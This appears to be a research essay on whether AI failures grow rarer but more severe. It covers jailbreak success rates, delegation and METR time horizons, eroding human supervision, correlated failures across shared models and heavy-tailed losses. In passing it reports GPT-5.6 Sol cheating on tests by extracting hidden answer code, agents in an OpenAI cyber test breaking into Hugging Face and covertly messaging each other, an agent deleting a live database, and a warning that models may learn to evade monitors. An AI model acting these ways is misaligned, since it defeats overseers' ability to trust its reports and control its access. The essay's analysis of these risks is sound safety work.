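| 0.05% | about 1,400 | about 4,600 |

If the failure rate falls tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to find a failure. That is a serious obstacle for a person typing each attempt by hand but a minor one for a program that sends thousands.

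Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can predict too many failures or too few. At a 0.5% success rate, about 12,000 attempts spread evenly over 37 scenarios should have broken Opus 4.5 in about 30 of them, but contestants broke it in only 13. They may have concentrated on the easy scenarios, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than the average suggests. Argon did worse than the formula predicts. It failed in 13 scenarios within the first 150 attempts, which implies about 26 by the 320th, but it failed in 34. Some of that difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the attacking agents learned from their failures.

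Whether a lower success rate deters attackers depends on the prize and the cost of each attempt. An attack pays if the success rate times the prize exceeds that cost. With a prize of $50 and a cost of one cent per attempt, even a 0.05% success rate pays, because the average return is 2.5 cents. If the provider detects attempts and closes accounts, raising the cost to $1 per attempt, neither 0.05% nor 0.5% pays for the same prize. With a prize of $100,000, however, a 0.05% success rate still returns an average of $50 per attempt.

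Defences that make attacks rarer and more expensive will first deter attackers who stand to gain little. The remaining attackers will tend to be those with a lot to gain, so the average successful attack will do more harm than before. That would be a partial escape from automation's pattern.

Detection works only if the attacker has to practise on the system under attack. Someone who can download the model, or rent the same assistant, can make the failed attempts in private and send the victim only the one that worked. An attack that works on one copy may work on every other copy.

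### Defences in layers and searching first

Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence rather than relying only on training the model. If one filter stops 90% of attacks and a second independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But adaptive attackers can look for inputs that pass both. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not solve the problem, although they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues favour designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what the agent does. This kind of layer need not depend on anyone recognising an attack.

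The most promising reply is that defenders can search for faults too. Engineers have long used accelerated testing, which exposes a product to harsher conditions than normal to reveal failures that would otherwise take years to appear. Pan and colleagues include adversarial inputs among the stresses that could reveal AI failures sooner. Developers have begun to use this approach. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, in which an attacking model plays against a defending one to make the defender more robust.

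Defenders have some advantages. They can start work before release, and they can fix a fault for all users at once. In the nine rounds of the Go experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a developer with enough computing power to find an attack would need little more to fix it. But the fixes gave little protection against other attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually be enough, though nobody has yet shown this, even for Go.

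Attackers will also get better models. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Gemini Flash models, Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. Agents running on two of the downloadable models broke it in about 3% of scenarios, and agents running on Argon itself broke it in 13%. A model that is safe against one year's attackers may become vulnerable the next year even if it hasn't changed. Most aviation accidents did not involve this problem, because hazards such as mountains and storms do not adapt to better warning systems.

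## Delegation: wider permissions and thinner supervision

An agent's permissions limit what it can do, whether it has been hijacked or makes an ordinary mistake. People set those permissions when they delegate a task. An agent that summarises a mailbox only needs to read it, but one that handles a company's refunds needs to change customer records and move money.

The worry is that every success leads people to delegate more:

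1. As AI succeeds more often, people give it larger tasks and wider permissions.
2. They also check its work less.
3. So each remaining failure can do more damage before anyone stops it, even if the model itself has improved.

This argument combines two changes that a company can make separately. One is to widen an agent's reach, which is the amount of damage that its task and permissions make possible. The other is to reduce supervision, which makes it less likely that someone will stop a failure before it does that damage. For example, a company could leave an agent unwatched all night with a copy of its database, or let it work on the live database while an engineer approves every command.

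### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of how much work an agent could take over. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent should complete on half its attempts. The horizon therefore measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent takes, and agents typically finish several times faster than people. To estimate it, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of success rate against human completion time.

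In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, this is because only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

Cheating makes estimates of the 50% time horizon more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs. An agent like this would also mislead a user who judges it only by whether the tests pass.

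*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement. Faisal relays the figures from another news outlet, *The Information*, so they are best treated as provisional.

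### From half the time to nearly always

Few people would hand over important work that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to estimate what an agent can do more reliably. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task it can finish with probability p is then

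T(p) = T(50%) × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the failure rate is constant if a parameter k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts Hamilton's estimate that k is about 0.6 for most agents. The ratio in brackets then has to be raised to the power 1/k, which makes the reliable tasks much shorter.

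| Required success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 second |

METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos is 3 hours 6 minutes, which lies between the two predictions and closer to the second. Earlier models showed a similar gap. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies about three times.

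The bottom two rows are little more than guesses. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Hamilton objects that a curve like METR's forces the error rate on easy tasks towards zero, but even the best systems make occasional random errors.

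If an agent's failure rate fell during a task, a user could supervise it less closely after a good start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve cannot justify this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is one hour for the hard half of tasks and 16 hours for the easy half, with a constant failure rate in each. Its overall success rate drops by 27% over the first hour of task length, but by only about 6% per hour between four and eight hours. The drop slows because the agent fails nearly all hard tasks of that length, so most of its successes are on easy ones.

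METR's results look like a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

Zhao also compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that the failure rate falls. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, it seemed to rise, as it would if errors compounded. This result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and Zhao notes that human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. But nobody has shown that an agent is safer to leave unsupervised after it has worked for an hour without failing.

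### Delegating up to the limit

Suppose a company has 1,200 hours of work and gives its agent the longest tasks it can complete 80% of the time. Those tasks were 15 minutes long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, and are about three hours long for Mythos. When a task fails, the company loses all the work in it.

| | Tasks | Failures | Work lost per failure | Total work lost |
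|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, 15-minute tasks | 4,800 | 960 | 15 minutes | 240 hours |
| Newer agent, 3-hour tasks | 400 | 80 | 3 hours | 240 hours |
| Newer agent, 15-minute tasks | 4,800 | about 88 | 15 minutes | about 22 hours |

When the company moves to three-hour tasks, one task in five still fails and the company still loses 240 hours. Per hour of work, failures have become twelve times rarer and twelve times larger. This is the rare-but-severe pattern, but total harm is unchanged because the company has used the whole improvement to take on bigger tasks. If damage grows faster than task length, perhaps because long tasks need access to live systems, total harm rises.

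If the company keeps its tasks short, the newer agent loses less than a tenth as much work, assuming Ord's constant rate. With k = 0.6, the agent would fail about 235 times and lose 59 hours, a quarter of the original loss. But someone has to check 4,800 results instead of 400, and some jobs do not divide into short pieces.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of an Anthropic study, suggests that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. This is evidence against the strong version of the first premise, in which users always delegate as much as agents can handle.

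People may need to stay cautious for a long time, though. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon (the length of task it completes 99% of the time) is about one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about 22 months after they reach 50%. If the failure rate instead falls as a task goes on, with k = 0.6, the wait is about three years.

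An agent's permissions can also grow much faster than its tasks. The agent at PocketOS was doing a small job in a test environment, but its token gave it enough access to delete the company's live database.

### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic's study analysed millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking. According to the website jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The longest runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

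These figures support the second premise, with some complications. The Anthropic study notes that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn what Claude can do. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than newer ones, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users stepped in when something seemed unusual. They may have replaced routine approvals with more selective supervision, which could be just as good, but the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

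Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. Users may be approving requests without checking them, but we would also expect a high rate if most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user who rejects those ten and 60 others has the same 93% approval rate as a bored user who rejects 70 at random, but the bored user lets through about nine of the ten dangerous requests.

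One reason to suspect boredom is that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. That is a long time to stay alert for rare dangers if attention fades as quickly as Bainbridge described.

### What supervision does to the supervisor

Supervisors often accept bad advice from a machine. Simkute and colleagues describe a spacecraft simulator experiment in which operators followed the automation's recommendations without properly assessing them and missed failures. In another study, air traffic controllers were better at spotting conflicts between aircraft with no automation than with unreliable automation.

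Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect with a language model in 2023. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem deliberately chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without AI. On tasks that suited the model, its users worked faster and produced better results. Newer models would mislead people less often, but users also have less reason to check a model that is usually right.

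Some of the clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to about 22%. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. The AI was a narrow image-recognition tool, but Bainbridge's point about skill decay applies to any reliable machine.

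Mitchell and colleagues expect people who supervise agents to lose skill in the same way, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the agents could also get worse, because developers may use approvals to train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not show that it has happened.

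One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough to keep up. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have worked out for themselves when to step in, which is some evidence for the objection.

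The paper's remedies include rotating staff, having them practise without AI, and asking them to record their own decision before they see the agent's. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. This idea deserves wide use because it measures the share of bad actions that a reviewer catches, which an approval rate cannot. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it amounts to workplace surveillance.

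### Where each safeguard acts

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when harm occurs. Multiplying the last two gives conditional severity, the average harm per failure. Better models mainly lower P(F), supervision lowers the chance that a failure leads to harm, and narrow permissions or good backups limit the size of the harm.

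In the paper's hypothetical example, a lender's AI makes an error on 3% of 1,000 monthly loan applications, and each harmful error costs $50,000. If 85% of the errors take effect, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, it loses $225,000. Now suppose the lender drops the reviews because the AI has improved. To keep its losses level, it needs an AI that makes errors 5.7 times less often (85 ÷ 15). If it also lets the AI handle loans on which an error costs twice as much, the AI has to be about 11 times better. (These figures leave out what the lender saves on reviewers.)

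The formula assumes that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah admit that the rate might fall as automation increases, if companies test highly automated systems more rigorously, or rise, if those systems make so many decisions that they encounter more edge cases.

Delegation creates a more basic problem for the assumption, because people give harder tasks to an agent they trust. If they always delegate up to the 80% horizon, P(F) stays at 20% however much the model improves. The average harm can also rise, since longer tasks may involve higher stakes and more steps before anyone notices a mistake. A company that estimates the benefit by lowering one factor in the formula and holding the other two constant will therefore tend to overestimate it.

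The paper's main case study shows how hard it is to separate the factors. In 2012 a faulty software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and the chance that a failure causes harm at 90%, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing (440 ÷ (0.9 × 500)). But a single disaster cannot show how likely it was beforehand. If every deployment had carried that risk, the firm would have gone bankrupt long before. The case is better evidence about supervision, because losses of nearly $10 million a minute leave people very little time to react.

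### Limits, reversals and AI reviewers

A company can choose to give an agent narrow permissions. It can let the agent read records without changing them, cap its refunds at $100, or block its access to live data. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions, can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. A fixed cap works even when the supervisor is tired, but people can loosen it later, just as many Claude Code users turn off manual approval. They will be most tempted to do so where a limit prevents the most useful work. For instance, an agent that cannot access live systems is safer, but it cannot repair an outage at night.

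Companies can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding outgoing payments for an hour. Unlike manual approval, this barely slows the agent down and requires little attention while things go well. But it helps only if someone notices the failure in time, so it offers little protection against errors that go unnoticed for months, and it can't undo the leak of a confidential file.

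An AI reviewer could do much of the checking, since it does not get bored and can read every step of a long run. If it catches 80% of dangerous requests, it may do worse than an alert expert, but it does far better than the bored user in the example above, who catches 7%. It can also pass on only the difficult cases, and if those are 50 of 1,000 requests, a person has time to study each one.

The effects of these safeguards multiply because one reduces how many failures occur and the other reduces the harm each one does. If a reviewer stops 80% of failures and tighter limits reduce the average harm of the rest by 80%, expected loss falls by 96% with the same model. This assumes that the company does not respond by giving the agent riskier work and that the reviewer can recognise a failure. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors surface quickly, whereas assessing legal work requires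 a qualified practitioner. An AI reviewer that does well on code may therefore do much worse on contracts.

To detect cheating in its tests, METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then check. OpenAI's internal monitoring also caught GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, according to The Decoder. METR found it reassuring that the behaviour was so obvious, since this suggests that more serious problems would be detected too. But it warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. A reviewer can also miss an error that the agent isn't hiding, especially if the reviewer runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes.

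## Shared models: when many systems fail together

An AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks is a small example of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because of something they share, such as a model, a power supply or a faulty update.

Correlation can make failures more severe without making them more frequent. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail each year, give or take 3. If the firms instead all depend on one component that breaks once a century on average, the average is still 10 firms a year, but all 1,000 fail in the year it breaks and none fail in other years.

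Each firm fails as often as before, but failure events are now 1,000 times rarer (one a century instead of ten a year) and 1,000 times larger. This is the rare-but-severe pattern, with the same total harm as before.

Total harm rises if each firm loses more when the others fail too. Customers of a payment company that fails alone can switch to a competitor, but not if every competitor has also failed. If a failure costs $1 million on its own and $5 million when everyone fails, the expected loss rises from $10 million a year to $50 million. The worst year's losses are also harder to cover, even at $1 million per failure. A fund of $20 million would cover independent failures in all but one or two years in a thousand, but covering a failure of all 1,000 firms would take $1 billion.

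Most real systems fall between these extremes. For n firms that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures (roughly, how far a typical year strays from the average) is

√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

| Correlation between any two firms | Average failures per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
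| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.01 between firms' failures would be almost impossible to notice in any two firms, but across 1,000 firms it more than triples the spread in the total number of failures.

### The argument from shared models

The case that AI makes this problem worse is short:

1. A few models serve a great many users.
2. Copies of a model share its faults.
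3. So errors that were once scattered among many people and systems can now coincide.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an extreme version in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, in which society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". A local shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, puts a few systems in conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and so on.

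Christiano also assumes that some of these systems seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating once cooperation no longer serves that goal. The cascade could happen without such behavior, and even without a shared model. It requires only systems that depend on each other and cope badly with the same kind of surprise. The essay presents a scenario and no measurements, so we can't use it to estimate how likely any of this is.

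### Where the 80% figure comes from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, states that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The figure traces back to Menlo Ventures' *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), which attributes to the three companies 88% of the usage that businesses pay for when their software calls a language model. Anthropic has 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

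This estimate measures spending rather than the number of deployments, so a company that uses an expensive model counts for more than one that uses a cheap model equally often. It relies on a survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies. Menlo Ventures has also invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first.

Other data support the three companies' combined share better than their ranking. Langfuse (2025), whose software records what AI applications do, reports that the same three companies account for about 76% of usage among its customers, but puts OpenAI at 55% and Anthropic at only 7%. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) finds that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents it covers rely on models from these three companies. The first premise therefore looks sound, at least for businesses and the best-known agents.

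By Menlo's figures, a flaw at one provider would affect at most 40% of the market, not 80%. The share would probably be lower still, because each provider offers several models with different weaknesses. Trout and colleagues add that most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

A backup model from a second provider helps in an outage, when the first model has obviously stopped working. It helps much less when the first model keeps running but gives bad answers, because nothing prompts anyone to switch. It also does not help if the second model makes the same mistake.

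### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they checked whether the two had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

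| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On HELM, sharing a company added about two percentage points to a pair's agreement. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by more than 13 points. A firm that switches from one leading model to another for diversity may therefore get less of it than it expects.

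Agreement on wrong answers is only part of the problem, because two models can also tend to fail on the same questions. A standard measure of this is error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they instead agree on 91%, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% by chance. The second model is then right on only 45% of the first one's errors, rather than 90%, which makes it a much weaker check.

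*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure so that it also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers.

The similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This bias is a problem for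 plans to replace tired human reviewers with AI.

Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong for 2% of questions, those questions make up less than a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but a quarter of those of a model that scores 92%. Two good models would often agree on the true answer to such a question and both be marked wrong. Similarly, Kim and colleagues mention that some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models may be more likely to choose them. Both studies also use multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply well to today's agents.

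### What similar models do to job applicants

Economists and philosophers worried about this before language models became common. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. They showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm would have used alone.

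Kim and colleagues tested the idea with 20 language models that rated real résumés for real job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms hiring for the same job each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable, but the models' similarity clearly matters. If every firm used the same ranking, the same 75% of applicants would receive no interview.

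Results were more favorable to shared models in a second simulation, where each firm had one vacancy and applicants with several offers could choose among them. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used one model. Among the arrangements that used language models, this one was the worst for firms. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. So diversity is valuable, but a firm may be right to give up some of it for a better model.

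### Which errors repeat across copies

Copies of a model do not make all their errors together, because some errors are random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a useful way to separate the two kinds:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a model's tendency to pick a particular wrong answer, and variance is its tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. The paper likens failures from variance to industrial accidents, and failures from bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective.

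If N copies of a model make independent random errors, averaging their answers gives an expected squared error of bias² + variance/N. If bias² and variance are both 50, averaging ten copies reduces the variance term to 5 but leaves the bias term at 50. Adding copies can therefore remove nearly all of the random error but none of the systematic error.

The same distinction applies to the 1,000 firms. Two models might each fail on 1% of tasks, one at random and the other always on the same tasks. If all the firms give the first model the same task on the same day, it will fail at about ten of them. If they give the task to the second model, there is a 1% chance that it will fail at all of them.

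Rabanser and colleagues found that today's agents are inconsistent, which has the benefit of making them less likely to fail together. Developers are trying to make agents more consistent. If they succeed without removing the underlying mistakes, the remaining failures will be more likely to coincide.

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports a synthetic experiment in which variance came to dominate the error as models grew. If this held generally, the errors of large models would mostly average out. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement Kim and colleagues measured, at least for multiple-choice questions, because purely random errors would not produce the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors in long agent tasks may average out more, since those tasks leave more room for chance.

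Even a fully systematic error will make many copies of a model fail together only if a common trigger affects them at the same time. If the copies encounter the triggering situation at different times, they will fail one by one.

### A power cut and a swarm of agents

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was such a trigger. It hit about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

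Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and cars waited in the road. These requests would have caused little trouble on an ordinary day, when one broken light affects a few cars.

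Waymo's system is built for driving, so the case is weak evidence of how general-purpose AI behaves in a crisis. But it shows that a fleet can run out of human help even if each car rarely needs any. A company that staffs for the average number of handovers will have too few people when many come at once. The cars also failed relatively safely, by stopping, though a stopped car can still delay an ambulance.

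In the second case, general-purpose agents in an OpenAI test of cyber skills broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages.

The 700 agents are extremely unlikely to have gone astray independently. They may have shared a fault, or they may have influenced each other. Using several models would offer some protection against a shared fault, but perhaps not against influence that spreads through messages. About 500 agents did not take part, so whatever the agents had in common did not determine what each of them did.

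One company ran all of these agents. Reid and colleagues expect harder cases when agents from different organisations interact, because this can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Trout and colleagues compare such feedback to a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to withdraw.

### Repairing every copy at once

Defenders of shared models can reply that a shared fault can be fixed for everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each build their own system, each with a different hidden fault, and repair it after the first failure. They will have 1,000 failures in total. If they share one system with one fault, the first failure can alert all of them. If there is one failure a day across all the firms, and it takes 30 days to find and install a fix, there will be about 30 failures in total.

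Commercial aviation is close to a monoculture, since most large jets come from Boeing or Airbus, yet its accidents have become both rarer and less deadly. When investigators find a design fault after one crash, regulators can order a repair to every aircraft of that type. An industry with hundreds of unique designs would have to learn many of the same lessons repeatedly.

Some evidence suggests that this can work for AI. When an update to GPT-4o in 2025 made the model too flattering, OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Trout and colleagues also cite a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data. They note that security researchers, not criminals, found most of the documented weaknesses of this kind. Replacing much of the software every few months also helps, because a hidden flaw then has less time to do harm.

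The calculation with 30 failures assumes that failures happen one at a time. A power cut breaks that assumption, and so does an attacker who saves up a working attack and uses it on everyone at once. Trout and colleagues report that attacks able to disrupt nearly all agents at once have so far only been demonstrated and have not caused a major loss. Still, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers, because they consider this kind of risk currently uninsurable.

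A repair can also cause many systems to fail together. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. No language model was involved, so this danger is older than general-purpose AI. A provider can reduce it by sending each update to a small group first. If 1% of the 1,000 firms receive a bad update before the others, ten firms fail instead of all of them, provided the fault appears before the update goes further.

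### People share errors too

A fair comparison also has to include the mistakes that professionals share because they read the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and copy each other. For decades, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. Gilbert and colleagues (2005) concluded that evidence of the danger was available from 1970, and that acting on it might have prevented more than 50,000 deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Health authorities did not generally reverse the advice until around 1990.

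That was a correlated failure on a terrible scale, and no software update could fix it. An AI system that gave the same bad advice might spread it faster, but its developer could correct it within days of accepting the evidence. But the slow part in 1970 was recognising the mistake, and a model trained on the medical literature of the time would probably have repeated it.

People do seem more varied than models in some respects. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. But giving more varied creative responses doesn't necessarily mean making more varied mistakes. The agreement rates on HELM and Hugging Face compare models with random guessing, not with people, and people may also tend to choose the same wrong answers. To find out whether replacing people with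 models makes errors more alike, researchers would have to give both the same questions and compare how often two people make the same mistake with how often two models do.

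## Whether the failures that remain are worse

Silent errors, deliberate attacks, wide permissions and shared models could each make the average failure more harmful. Few people have tried to measure whether this has happened. Most benchmarks count failures without rating their severity, and most records from real use give the number of incidents but little information about the harm each one caused.

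### Why an error rate cannot reveal a heavy tail

Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but one financial loss can easily exceed the next thousand combined. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are common enough to dominate the total. The simplest example is a power law:

share of failures that cost more than x = (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here x₀ is the smallest cost and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, failures that cost at least ten times as much are about 32 times rarer (10^1.5). If α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, so the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as more losses are recorded, until something outside the formula limits their size, such as a company having nothing left to lose.

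An error rate gives every failure the same weight, so it doesn't show how severe the worst failures are. Recording the cost of each failure helps, but a small sample can easily miss the rare, expensive ones. If nearly all of a system's failures cost $100 but one in a thousand costs $1 million, the average is about $1,100. Someone who records 100 failures has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, and would then estimate the average at $100.

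More data corrects this only slowly. Halving the uncertainty in the average takes about four times as many failures with a light tail, and about eight times as many with a power law of exponent 1.5. The problem is worse for reliable systems, because a model that fails a tenth as often must be used ten times as much to produce the same number of failures.

The closest measured tail comes from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that each hit at least two organisations. They ranked the incidents by number of victims, as a stand-in for economic loss, and estimated a tail exponent of 0.74, which means that an incident ten times as large is only about 5.5 times rarer.

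That would be a very heavy tail, but the data fit a lognormal distribution about equally well, and a lognormal predicts less extreme large events. People also act to limit the biggest disasters. Henderson and colleagues mention that while the NotPetya malware was spreading, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers by hand. The incidents in the study were not AI failures, though a failing AI agent would often do its damage through the same kinds of software.

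### Two models with the same error rate

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) uses a method from seismology to compare how severe language models' errors are. Wang, an independent researcher, gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. An answer that is right except for a wrong detail scores 1, one built around a false central claim scores 3, and one that is largely confident invention, such as a court case that never happened, scores 4.

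Seismologists have found that the number of earthquakes falls steadily with magnitude. Wang applies the same relation to errors:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors that score m or higher, a reflects how many errors there are overall, and b is the slope. A smaller slope means a heavier tail, with severe errors more common relative to mild ones.

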